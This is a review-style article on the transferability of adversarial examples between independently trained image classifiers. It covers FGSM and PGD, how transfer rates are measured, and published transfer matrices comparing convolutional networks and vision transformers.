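# Transferability of adversarial examples between independently trained models

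## What does it mean for an adversarial example to transfer?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and deliberately so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although a person would still classify it correctly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the best-known case. They added an imperceptible pattern to a photograph of a panda, and GoogLeNet, an image classifier that had recognised the panda, labelled the new image a gibbon with high confidence. The example transfers if a second model, which played no part in computing the alteration, misclassifies it too. (The word has nothing to do with transfer learning, in which developers reuse what one model has learned to train another.)

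Adversarial examples also exist for text, speech and malware detectors, but researchers have studied them most in images, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*. Images also make the definitions easiest to picture.

### Classifiers, losses and budgets

A classifier is a function f that assigns each input x one class from a fixed list. For an image, x is a row of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. A neural network computes a probability for every class from these numbers and predicts the most probable class. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, called its parameters, to lower the loss L(x, y), which measures how badly the network's output for x fits the correct class y. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y. It is near zero when that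 probability is close to one and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero.

Training uses the derivative of the loss with respect to the parameters. We can just as easily hold the parameters fixed and differentiate with respect to the input. This gives the input gradient, ∇ₓL(x, y), which contains, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Its sign shows whether brightening or darkening the pixel would make the model's answer worse.

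Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that introduced the term "adversarial example", searched for the smallest perturbation that would push an image into a chosen wrong class. Most later work instead fixes a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed, and asks whether any perturbation within it causes an error. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) give a typical definition in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*: x′ = x + δ is an adversarial example if the norm of δ is at most ε and either f(x′) ≠ f(x) or f(x′) = t, for a class t chosen in advance. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, replace f(x′) ≠ f(x) with f(x′) ≠ y, where y is the true label. The two conditions are equivalent when the model classifies the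 original image correctly, and there is little reason to attack an image that it already misclassifies.

A norm measures the size of δ, and two norms are the most common. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Under an L∞ budget of ε = 8/255, each red, green and blue brightness value in an image can move by at most 8 in either direction on the usual scale of 0 to 255, about 3 per cent of the range. A red value of 120, for example, can end up anywhere between 112 and 128. Papers that keep the 0–255 scale write the same budget as ε = 8. Every value can change by the full amount at once. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three values each, or 3,072 values in total. A perturbation that shifts all of them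 by 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than fifty times the change to any one value.

A perturbation budget chosen for one dataset does not apply to another. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues let each pixel change by up to a quarter of the full brightness range, reasoning that each pixel amounts to "ink" or "no ink" and that people can easily read the perturbed images.

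"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" gives a simple argument for why tiny changes can add up. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum w·x of its n inputs. Shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. With ε = 8/255 and n = 3,072, the sum rises by about 96 times the average weight size, though nobody would notice the changes to the inputs. Random noise of the same size barely changes the sum, because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that about half of MNIST digits were still classified correctly under noise so heavy that they were hardly readable, while none were under adversarial perturbations about one-sixteenth the size.

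### Two ways of computing the perturbation

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, applies that argument to a neural network in one step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, set out versions for both of the goals an attacker may have:

untargeted: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

targeted: x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t))

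Here x is the original image, y its correct class, t the target class, and sign replaces each entry of the gradient by +1 or −1, so that every pixel value moves by the whole budget. An untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model predicts any class other than y, adds the step to raise the loss for the correct class. A targeted attack, which succeeds only if the model predicts t, subtracts the step to lower the loss computed with t as the correct class. For an L2 budget, Liu and colleagues replace the sign by the gradient divided by its length, which keeps the gradient's direction. In either case, the attacker then clips x′ to the range of valid pixel values.

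FGSM relies on a single gradient, measured at x, to stay accurate across the whole budget. In a deep network it often does not, since the gradient changes as the input moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many short steps and measures the gradient afresh at each:

untargeted: xᵢ₊₁ = Π( xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵢ, y)) )

targeted: xᵢ₊₁ = Π( xᵢ − α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵢ, t)) )

The index i counts the steps, and α is the length of each. Π is the projection, which brings the image back inside the budget if a step takes it outside. With an L∞ budget, this means clipping any pixel value that differs from the original by more than ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from a random point within the budget. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8, they took 7 steps of size 2, or 20 for their hardest test. Seven steps of size 2 could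 change a pixel value by 14, so the projection is needed to keep the change within 8.

The extra computation makes the attack more successful against the model it targets. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, Kurakin and colleagues measured error rates of 63 to 69 per cent under one-step FGSM, and above 99 per cent under an attack that took repeated steps towards the class the model scored as least likely. Both are white-box results, meaning that the attacker had the parameters of the model being attacked.

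### Source model and victim model

Each of these formulas uses the gradient of one model, the source model, which much of the literature calls the "surrogate" or "substitute". The finished x′ is then given to the victim model, which is trained separately and isn't used in computing x′. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) formally defines transfer for an x′ that has already succeeded on the source. An untargeted example transfers if the victim predicts anything but y, and a targeted one transfers if the victim predicts t.

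*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) calls the model that receives the transferred example the "victim". Most papers call it the "target model", which is easy to confuse with the "target class", the class the attacker wants the model to predict. The glossary in Gu and colleagues' survey lists both terms within a few lines of each other. If an attacker computes a perturbation that makes the source model classify a panda as a gibbon, the target class, and the victim classifies the same image as a sloth, the targeted attack has failed even though the victim made an error. It is safer to use "target" only for the class and to call the model the "victim".

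Universal perturbations are general in a different sense. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern that changes a model's prediction on most images it is added to. Universality therefore concerns one perturbation and many images, while transfer concerns one altered image and more than one model. A perturbation can have both properties. They computed a pattern on the network VGG-19 that moved no pixel value by more than 10 out of 255. It changed that network's prediction on 77.8 per cent of ImageNet validation images, and the predictions of five other networks on at least 53 per cent. They called such patterns doubly universal.

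### What "independently trained" covers

Two models are independently trained if they share no parameters and neither was trained using the other. A copy that an attacker trains on the victim model's outputs is therefore not independent of the victim, though researchers often discuss the two cases together.

The most similar models differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Mądry and colleagues used a source model of this kind, a second copy of the same network that they initialised and trained separately. Models differ more when their architectures differ. Liu and colleagues tested transfer between GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and three versions of ResNet, which differ from one another in depth and from the other two networks in how their layers connect.

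The models can also differ in their training data. Szegedy and colleagues split MNIST's 60,000 training images into two disjoint halves and trained networks on each. The training method can differ as well. In adversarial training, developers compute adversarial examples against a model while it learns and train it to classify them correctly. Mądry and colleagues attacked a network trained this way with examples computed against a copy trained only on unaltered images.

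Models differ most when they come from different learning algorithms. Papernot and colleagues distinguish intra-technique transfer, such as between two neural networks, from cross-technique transfer, such as from a neural network to a decision tree or to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training examples. A decision tree has no gradient, so it cannot serve as a source for FGSM, and Papernot and colleagues had to devise a separate attack for trees. A tree can still be the victim of adversarial examples made with FGSM on another model.

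This ordering is rough, and experiments often change several things at once. For example, one of Szegedy and colleagues' comparisons changed both the half of the training data used and the layer sizes. Even at the far end of the ordering, the two models have the same task.

### Why the effect needs explaining

Szegedy and colleagues found that some adversarial perturbations made for one network also fool another trained from different random weights. This held even between networks trained on disjoint halves of the data, where the borrowed perturbations caused errors at least twice as often as random noise of the same size. The researchers had thought it natural to expect the exact form of the perturbations to depend on the training run, since runs that start from different random weights end with different parameters. Overfitting, in which a model memorises quirks of its training set, could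 not easily explain these shared errors. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that when two models misclassify the same adversarial example, they often choose the same wrong class.

Transfer lets an attacker target a model without access to its parameters, using gradients from the attacker's own model. Papernot and colleagues demonstrated this on commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, without knowing the classifiers' inner workings.

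Researchers have proposed four main explanations for transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so their gradients align and a change to the input that raises one model's loss tends to raise another's. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) argues that different models' decision boundaries, the sets of inputs at which a model's predicted class changes, lie so close together that a perturbation that carries an image well across one usually carries it across the other. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes transfer to separately trained models learning to rely on the same non-robust features, which are patterns in the data that do predict the class but whose link to it a small perturbation can reverse. Stevinson and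 colleagues attribute transfer to the way networks represent features internally. A network may encode more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions that interfere with one another, and they argue that models trained on similar data develop similar patterns of interference, which the same perturbation can exploit.

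## How is transfer measured?

A single adversarial example either transfers or does not, so papers report transferability as the fraction of examples that transfer. They usually call this fraction the "attack success rate", but they do not all use the same numerator or denominator.

### What counts as a success

The simplest measure is the victim's accuracy on perturbed images, the share it still classifies correctly. One minus this accuracy is the victim's error rate. The review and benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measures the success of untargeted transfer attacks by this error rate.

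The fooling rate is the share of images on which the perturbation changes the victim's prediction, whether or not the original prediction was correct. Computing it doesn't require knowing the correct class, which makes it convenient for commercial systems. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used it on Google Cloud Vision because that service's labels do not match ImageNet's classes. However, the fooling rate also counts an attack as successful when the perturbation corrects the victim's mistake, such as when it changes the prediction for an image of a wolf from "husky" to "wolf".

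For a targeted attack, the matching rate is the share of perturbed images that the victim model assigns to the target class. It cannot exceed the error rate on the same images.

All of these rates can be low simply because the victim is hard to fool with any attack. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, therefore also divide the transfer rate by the same attack's white-box success rate on the victim. In one test at ε = 4/255, PGD examples from an adversarially trained Swin network fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 7.0 per cent of images and an adversarially trained ConvNeXt on 2.2 per cent. White-box PGD, which has full access to the victim, fooled the ResNet-50 on 32.2 per cent and the ConvNeXt on 14.2 per cent. The ratios are 22 and 15 per cent, so most of the threefold gap in raw transfer comes from ConvNeXt being harder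 to fool even with full access.

### Which images belong in the denominator?

Tramèr and colleagues count an image only if the source and victim models both classify the original correctly and the perturbed version fools the source. They use this step, which they call prefiltering, to exclude the victim's ordinary mistakes and the attack's failures on the source model from the transfer rate.

A worked example shows how much this matters. Suppose that two models classify 1,000 unaltered images as follows.

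| | Victim right | Victim wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source right | 800 | 100 | 900 |
| Source wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The attacker perturbs only the 900 images that the source classifies correctly. Both models classify 800 of these correctly before the attack. Once perturbed, 760 of the 800 fool the source, and 304 of those 760 also fool the victim. The remaining 40 of the 800 fool neither model. The prefiltered transfer rate is 304/760, or 40 per cent. Over all 800 images, the rate is 304/800, or 38 per cent. If the 150 images that the victim already misclassified stay misclassified, its raw error on the whole set is (304 + 150)/1,000, or 45.4 per cent, and about a third of those errors predate the attack.

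The gap between the first two figures is small only because the attack nearly always works on the source. A weaker attack might fool the source on 400 of the 800 images, with 160 of these also fooling the victim. The prefiltered rate would still be 40 per cent, but the rate over all 800 images would drop to 20 per cent. The prefiltered rate is the natural choice for studying why examples that work on one model also work on another. It is a poor way to rank attacks because each attack's rate is computed over its own set of images, so an attack that fools the source only on the easiest images may look better than it is.

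Published protocols differ in which images they include. Wang, Zheng and colleagues use 500 images that every model under comparison classifies correctly, but don't require the attack to succeed on the source model. Zhao and colleagues use 5,000 images that four specific networks all classify correctly. Wang, Ge and colleagues divide by all the adversarial examples made from a set of 1,000 images, with no prefiltering in the formula.

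### Errors that would have happened anyway

Filtering images with one group of models does not remove those that a victim outside the group already misclassifies. Zhao and colleagues also tested an adversarially trained network with added denoising layers, which took no part in selecting the images. It misclassified 18.6 per cent of the unaltered images, and PGD's reported success rate against it was also 18.6 per cent. The attack seems to have achieved nothing, but a reader who saw only the success rate would conclude that almost one example in five transfers. Another attack had a success rate of 18.2 per cent, slightly below the error rate on unaltered images.

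Even after the clean error is subtracted, a transfer rate may include errors that any disturbance of the same size would cause by pushing images over a decision boundary. Every transfer rate should therefore be compared with the victim's error on the same images after random noise of the same norm and budget, for instance with each pixel value moved up or down by ε at random. If such noise made the victim err on 24 of the 800 images above, it would explain 3 of the 38 percentage points. Tramèr and colleagues' experiments on digits and malware give a reason to expect a low error from noise: decision boundaries lay further from the data in random directions than in adversarial directions or towards the nearest example from another class. The error still depends on the victim and the budget, so it has to be measured. Zhao and colleagues' main table has a row for unaltered images but none for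 noise.

This problem affects targeted attacks much less, because with a thousand classes, an ordinary mistake or a random disturbance will seldom produce the one class the attacker picked. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, gradient-based untargeted attacks from ResNet-50 all score between about 40 and 50 per cent against one adversarially trained victim, while most of the targeted attacks score 0.3 per cent or less.

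Wang, Zheng and colleagues suspect that distortion inflates many published transfer rates. The usual budget is ε = 16/255, and a perturbation of that size might damage the image enough to lower any model's accuracy, even if the models share no weakness. Yet their results suggest that size alone has little effect. PGD at 16/255 on an ordinary ResNet-50 produced images that fooled three other networks an average of 6.2 per cent of the time, while the best specialised attack reached 71.9 per cent on the same networks. If distortion explains the higher rate, it must depend on the perturbation's pattern as well as its largest pixel change. Transfer studies therefore need, at a minimum, a control that uses noise with the same norm as the attack.

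### Budget, steps, images and image size

Lowering the perturbation budget lowers the transfer rate. With the same ResNet-50 source, the best average that Wang, Zheng and colleagues found fell from 71.9 per cent at 16/255 to 14.3 per cent at 4/255, although the attack still fooled the source on 96.4 per cent of images. For targeted attacks, the best average was 11.7 per cent at 16/255 and 0.3 per cent at 4/255.

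The perturbation budget can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Zhao and colleagues tested CDA, which trains a separate network to generate perturbations, and DI, which randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient computation. Against the network Inception-v3 at a budget of 16/255, CDA succeeded on 97.8 per cent of images and DI on 69.8 per cent. At 8/255, CDA succeeded on 34.4 per cent and DI on 46.4 per cent. Zhao and colleagues describe their results at the two budgets as consistent, although these two attacks changed order.

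Perturbations held to the same norm limit can still differ in visibility. Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, paired an L∞ limit with SSIM, a score for how much of an image's structure survives. Zhao and colleagues found that nearly all of 23 transfer attacks were more visible than plain PGD under the same L∞ budget, as measured by several such scores. Ten graduate students who compared images in pairs judged those made by generator networks to be the worst in quality.

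The number of attack steps affects comparisons because attacks converge at different speeds. Zhao and colleagues found that attacks which accumulate gradients from earlier steps converge within ten steps and may transfer less well if they continue. They gave the other iterative attacks 50 steps to converge. Any single step count therefore favours one group, so they recommend plotting transfer against the number of steps.

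The choice of images affects both the measured transfer rate and its precision. For Google Cloud Vision, Zhao and colleagues were limited to 100 images per attack, and the rates were 55 per cent for PGD and 65 per cent for DI. With so few images, a ten-point gap could easily be due to chance. On ImageNet, they repeated their tests five times with 1,000 images, and the standard deviations were at most 1.3 points.

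A targeted test must also specify the target classes. Making a model mistake one breed of dog for another is presumably easier than making it mistake a dog for a teapot, so a matching rate is hard to interpret unless the paper reports whether the targets were random classes, similar ones or the least likely ones. Wang, Ge and colleagues use the target labels supplied with their image set, so every attack at least has the same task.

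Networks differ in the image size they expect. Zhao and colleagues prepared images of 299 × 299 pixels for Inception-v3 and 224 × 224 for their other models. If the source and victim expect different sizes, the experimenter has to resize the finished adversarial example, which blends neighbouring pixels and can weaken a finely tuned perturbation. The effect can be small. When Zhao and colleagues tested random enlargement by up to 10 per cent as a defence, PGD at 16/255 still succeeded on 98.2 per cent of images. Saving the image also changes it. Wang, Ge and colleagues point out that several studies test fractional pixel values, which a standard image file cannot hold, and they recommend saving every example as a PNG or JPG before showing it to the victim.

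### Published attacks under one protocol

So many settings can vary that a new attack can appear to beat an old one just because its inventors tested it under more favourable ones. To check for this, Zhao and colleagues sorted 23 attacks published between 2018 and 2023 into five categories by technique and equalised the main settings within each category. They made the adversarial examples from ImageNet photographs with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and tested them on undefended networks and 11 defences.

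The clearest reversal concerned attacks that, like DI, transform the image before computing its gradient. Several later ones average the gradient over many transformed copies, but their inventors had compared them with DI running on a single copy. With Inception-v3 as source and ResNet-50 as victim, an attack called VT with 20 copies beats DI with one, by 68.6 per cent to 65.4, but DI with 20 copies reaches 76.5 per cent. Zhao and colleagues concluded that DI, the earliest of the five attacks in this category, outperforms all its successors under equal conditions. The original paper on one successor, TI, had not compared it directly with DI, and TI proved consistently worse.

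DiffPure, a defence that uses an image-generating model to clean up inputs, had originally outperformed adversarial training in white-box tests. It did worse against CDA examples, which succeeded on 62.0 per cent of images, compared with 26.0 per cent for an adversarially trained network. However, this study's main table names ResNet-50 as the source model, while its list of settings gives the larger ResNet-152 for four of the five generator attacks, including CDA. Part of the generator attacks' lead over other categories may therefore come from the source model.

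The 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues covers far more attacks, in six categories. For most untargeted tests, they computed perturbations on ResNet-50, with ε = 16/255 and ten steps, and tried them on twelve victims: three convolutional networks (which slide small filters across the image), four transformers (which divide the image into patches and relate the patches to one another) and five defences. Here too, newer attacks often transferred less well than older ones. VMI-FGSM, an older attack that steadies the gradient by sampling points near the image, has an average success rate of 48.8 per cent over the twelve victims. Two later attacks in the same category, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, average 31.0 and 34.9 per cent.

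Those averages leave out ResNet-50, the source model. The benchmark's "average" column includes it, which mixes white-box success into a measure of transfer and sometimes changes the ranking of attacks. For example, the targeted attacks SU and IDAA have published averages of 10.8 and 8.7 per cent, but those include success rates on the source of 100 per cent for SU and 34.3 per cent for IDAA. Over the twelve victims alone, SU averages 3.4 per cent and IDAA 6.6 per cent.

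Zhao and colleagues rank Admix, an attack that blends a little of another image into the input, well below DI, whereas Wang, Ge and colleagues rank it above DI, with 67.7 per cent against 57.1 on Inception-v3. Their later benchmark adds momentum to both attacks, stops after ten steps and keeps settings specific to each attack. It also includes DEM, which averages gradients over several differently resized copies, much as DI does, and reaches 91.0 per cent on the same victim. That result fits Zhao and colleagues' view that the number of copies had hidden DI's strength. A few recent attacks still beat DEM on average, though Wang, Ge and colleagues warn that many gains require more computation and ask researchers to report it.

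Results can differ widely even when papers use the same software library. Both 2026 papers ran an attack called MEF with the library that Wang, Ge and colleagues maintain, using a ResNet-50 source and a perturbation limit of 16/255. Wang, Ge and colleagues report success rates of 68.4 per cent on a vision transformer and 88.3 per cent on a Swin, while Wang, Zheng and colleagues report 33.8 and 43.8 per cent. The second group first removed images that any model misclassified, but this can explain only a small part of the gap, since plain iterated FGSM scored just 7.5 per cent on the first group's vision transformer even with such mistakes counted as successes. The victims may differ in size, and the models may come from different training runs. Wang, Ge and colleagues note that newer versions of the standard ResNets, trained with stronger data augmentation, are more robust than older ones,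 and a paper that names its model only as "ResNet-50" does not identify the version.

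## Do adversarial examples transfer between architectures and learning algorithms?

### Small models on handwritten digits

Szegedy and colleagues produced the earliest matrix of transfer rates, using six classifiers trained on the same MNIST images. Three are linear classifiers, which score each class by a weighted sum of the pixels, and they differ only in weight decay, a training penalty that keeps the weights small. Two are networks with two hidden layers, of 100 or 200 units each. The sixth is a linear classifier that takes its input from the features of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. For each model, the researchers searched for the smallest perturbations that would reduce its accuracy on the training images to zero, then tested the other five models on the perturbed images.

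In the table below, rows are source models, columns are victim models, and each entry is the percentage of perturbed images that the victim misclassified. Distortion is the root-mean-square change per pixel, on a scale where the full brightness range is 1.

| Source | Linear, weak decay | Linear, medium decay | Linear, strong decay | 100-unit network | 200-unit network | Autoencoder | Distortion |
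|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak decay | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium decay | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 | 0.1 |
| Linear, strong decay | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 | 0.14 |
| 100-unit network | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 | 0.058 |
| 200-unit network | 38.2 | 14 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder | 23.4 | 16 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 | 0.086 |

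When models are tested only on adversarial examples made for other models, error rates range from 2 to 87.1 per cent, and the direction of transfer seems to matter a great deal. The medium-decay model's examples fool the weak-decay model on 87.1 per cent of images, while the weak-decay model's examples fool the medium-decay model on only 11.7 per cent. Since the medium-decay model already misclassifies 10 per cent of the unaltered training images, almost nothing transfers to it from the weak-decay model.

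But the two sources used perturbations of different sizes. The medium-decay model needed an average distortion of 0.1 before it misclassified everything, whereas the weak-decay model needed only 0.062. Another experiment by the same group suggests how much this could matter. They trained two networks with different layer sizes on the same 30,000 digits. Examples from one fooled the other on 26.2 per cent of images, against 6.25 per cent in the other direction. Enlarging the same perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 raised the rates to 98 and 96 per cent, which nearly eliminated the fourfold difference. Random noise of that size caused errors on less than 3 per cent of images.

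Distortion can't explain every asymmetry in the matrix, though. The weak-decay linear model and the 100-unit network are fooled by perturbations of nearly the same size, 0.062 and 0.058. Yet the network's examples fool the linear model on 28.9 per cent of images, while the linear model's examples fool the network on 2 per cent. Even after subtracting the linear model's ordinary error of 6.7 per cent from the first figure, the network's examples are about eleven times as effective.

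Papernot and colleagues compared models that differ much more. On MNIST they trained a convolutional network, a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier, logistic regression (a linear model of the kind just described) and a linear support vector machine. Like logistic regression, the linear support vector machine weighs and sums the pixels, but it places its boundary to leave the widest possible margin between classes. The sixth victim was a majority vote among these five models.

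Logistic regression gave highly transferable examples. The support vector machine misclassified 91.43 per cent of them, the decision tree 87.42 per cent and the majority vote 44.14 per cent. Among the victims, the decision tree was the most vulnerable, with error rates between 47.20 and 89.29 per cent depending on the source. The convolutional network was the most resistant, with rates between 0.82 and 38.27 per cent, and the nearest-neighbour classifier also held up well. (The matrix has cells for examples made against the victim itself, so these ranges may include them.)

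Transfer between logistic regression and a linear support vector machine is not very surprising, because both separate classes with flat boundaries in the same pixel space and differ mainly in how training positions those boundaries. Transfer from logistic regression to a decision tree is more surprising, because a tree instead compares one pixel at a time with a threshold. These thresholds also make the result harder to interpret. The attack changed pixels by up to a quarter of the brightness range, and a change that large might push many pixels past their thresholds whatever its pattern.

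The decision tree can't be compared fairly with the other models as a source of adversarial examples. Papernot and colleagues tuned most of their attacks to change the images by the same total amount, 11.5 per cent on average by their measure, but the attack on trees has no setting for the size of the change and altered the images by only 1.05 per cent. If the tree's examples rarely fool another model, the smaller change may be why.

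### Convolutional networks on photographs

Experiments on MNIST left open whether large networks would share errors on natural photographs. Liu and colleagues took 100 ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNet-152, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet all classify correctly. They used an iterative optimiser to perturb the photographs against each network, then tested them on the other four, where accuracy fell to between 5 and 39 per cent. GoogLeNet was the easiest to fool, classifying 5 per cent of VGG-16's examples correctly and at most 18 per cent of those from the ResNets. Its own examples transferred poorly, and the three ResNets classified 34 to 39 per cent of them correctly. Perturbing the photographs with a single gradient step of about the same size reduced accuracy on the other networks to between 7 and 25 per cent.

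These perturbations are large, with a root-mean-square size of about 23 on a scale of 0 to 255. The usual L∞ budget of 16/255 would cap that size at 16. When Liu and colleagues kept the distortion below 2, the examples still fooled the source model but transferred poorly. For every image, a single gradient step on VGG-16 could produce an example that transferred to ResNet-152, but only when they allowed distortions of up to about 81.

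The measurements give little evidence that the three ResNets fool one another more easily than other networks fool them. ResNet-50 kept 17 per cent accuracy on examples from VGG-16, 18 per cent on those from ResNet-152 and 21 per cent on those from ResNet-101. With 100 images, these gaps could be chance, and the one-step attack reverses the order, with 13 and 11 per cent for the two ResNets and 15 per cent for VGG-16. At this distortion most examples transfer between any two of the five networks, so similarity of design can make little difference.

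### Convolutional networks and vision transformers in 2021

Vision transformers made a stronger test of transfer between architectures possible because, unlike convolutional networks, they can relate distant parts of an image from the first layer. Two groups measured transfer between the two kinds of network within weeks of each other.

In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) compared vision transformers (ViT) with ordinary ResNets and with Big Transfer models (BiT), which are ResNets that, like the transformers, were pretrained on a larger image collection. For each pair of models, they took 1,000 images that both classified correctly, perturbed them using FGSM, PGD and a version of iterated FGSM with momentum, and reported the result for whichever attack transferred best. The table gives part of their ImageNet results,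 at a perturbation budget of about 16/255, as the percentage of the 1,000 perturbed images that fooled the victim model.

| Source | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 | BiT-50 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | – | 89.1 | 40.8 | 44.0 | 40.1 |
| ViT-L-16 | 90.9 | – | 40.0 | 43.7 | 40.8 |
| BiT-50 | 9.8 | 8.4 | – | 24.7 | 18.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 55.3 | – | 86.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 25.9 | 22.1 | 54.1 | 89.4 | – |

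Nearly nine in ten adversarial examples transferred between the two transformers, and the rate was similar between the two ordinary ResNets. Across architectures, 40 to 44 per cent transferred from transformer to ResNet, but only 19 to 26 per cent from ResNet to transformer.

The pattern on CIFAR-10 was similar at half the budget. Examples from ResNet-56 and ResNet-164 fooled the other network on 87.2 and 83.6 per cent of images, about as often as they fooled a separately trained copy of their source (85.9 and 85.7 per cent), so tripling the depth made little difference. Examples from the pure transformers fooled these ResNets on 13 to 20 per cent of images, and examples from the ResNets fooled the transformers on 5 to 9 per cent. Examples from a hybrid network that combines ResNet and transformer layers fooled the ResNets more often than those from any pure transformer, on 27 and 29 per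 cent of images. However, the hybrid was not much more vulnerable to examples from the ResNets than the pure transformers were, as these fooled it on only 9.7 per cent of images.

Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) found almost no transfer between transformers and ResNets in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*. They paired models pretrained on the same data, so differences in training images could not explain the result, and repeated the comparison for three training sets, the largest with about 300 million images. In one pair pretrained on the largest set, a PGD attack on the transformer cut its accuracy from 85.6 to 5.4 per cent, but the same perturbed images lowered the ResNet's accuracy by only 2.5 points. When the attack targeted the ResNet, its accuracy fell to 8.1 per cent and the transformer's fell by 0.4 points. Transfer was not much stronger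 in any of the twelve pairs they tested.

The two studies do not really conflict, because they used different perturbation budgets. Bhojanapalli and colleagues let each pixel value change by at most one grey level out of 255, about one-sixteenth of the ImageNet budget that Mahmood and colleagues used. Liu and colleagues had already found that small distortions failed to transfer among convolutional networks. Without a test of one ResNet's examples on another at the same budget, we cannot tell how much of the failure comes from the change of architecture and how much from the size of the perturbation. The two studies do agree on the direction of the effect. In all twelve pairs, the ResNet lost more accuracy to the transformer's PGD examples than the transformer lost to the ResNet's, though the differences are often a fraction of a percentage point.

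Bhojanapalli and colleagues drew the perturbations as images and saw that those made on transformers lined up with the borders of the patches, whereas those made on ResNets had no such grid. Both kinds of network did poorly on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that other researchers had selected because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. A transformer trained only on standard ImageNet reached 7.0 per cent accuracy, and a comparable ResNet reached 6.3 per cent. The two kinds of network therefore misclassify many of the same photographs, even where tiny perturbations made on one do not cause errors in the other.

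### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer matrices use stronger attacks and more architectures, and the gap in them is smaller. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) used four small networks as sources: the convolutional DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV2, and the transformer ViT-Tiny. The victims were eight larger networks, seven of them convolutional and one a transformer, ViT-Base. They also trained adversarially robust versions, but the figures here are for ordinarily trained sources and victims. The attack, MIG, adds up gradients over copies of the image that range from almost black to full brightness, and carries over momentum from earlier steps. The perturbation budget was 16/255.

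Awad and colleagues report each victim model's accuracy on the same 2,000 images before and after the attack, so the drop can be calculated for each transfer. Convolutional victims lost an average of 50 percentage points to examples from convolutional sources and 36 points to examples from ViT-Tiny. ViT-Base lost 50 points to examples from ViT-Tiny and an average of 31 to those from convolutional sources. Attacks therefore reduced accuracy by 14 to 19 points less when they crossed between the two kinds of architecture.

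The choice of source within one kind mattered about as much. Across the seven convolutional victims, EfficientNet-B0's examples lowered accuracy by 58 points on average, and MobileNetV2's by 40. ViT-Tiny's examples lowered the accuracy of two of those victims, ResNet-RS-152 and EfficientNetV2-L, slightly more than MobileNetV2's did. The averages for transformers should carry less weight than those for convolutional networks, because there was only one transformer source and one transformer victim, both of the same basic design.

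The choice of attack can matter even more. Wang, Ge and colleagues ran several attacks on ResNet-50 at the same budget for their 2026 benchmark. The results for four of them, again given as percentages of images misclassified, show the range. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional, and ViT and Swin are transformers.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
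| Iterated FGSM | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Iterated FGSM with momentum | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| L2T | 95.1 | 90.7 | 63.2 | 86.4 |
| OPS | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 96.3 |

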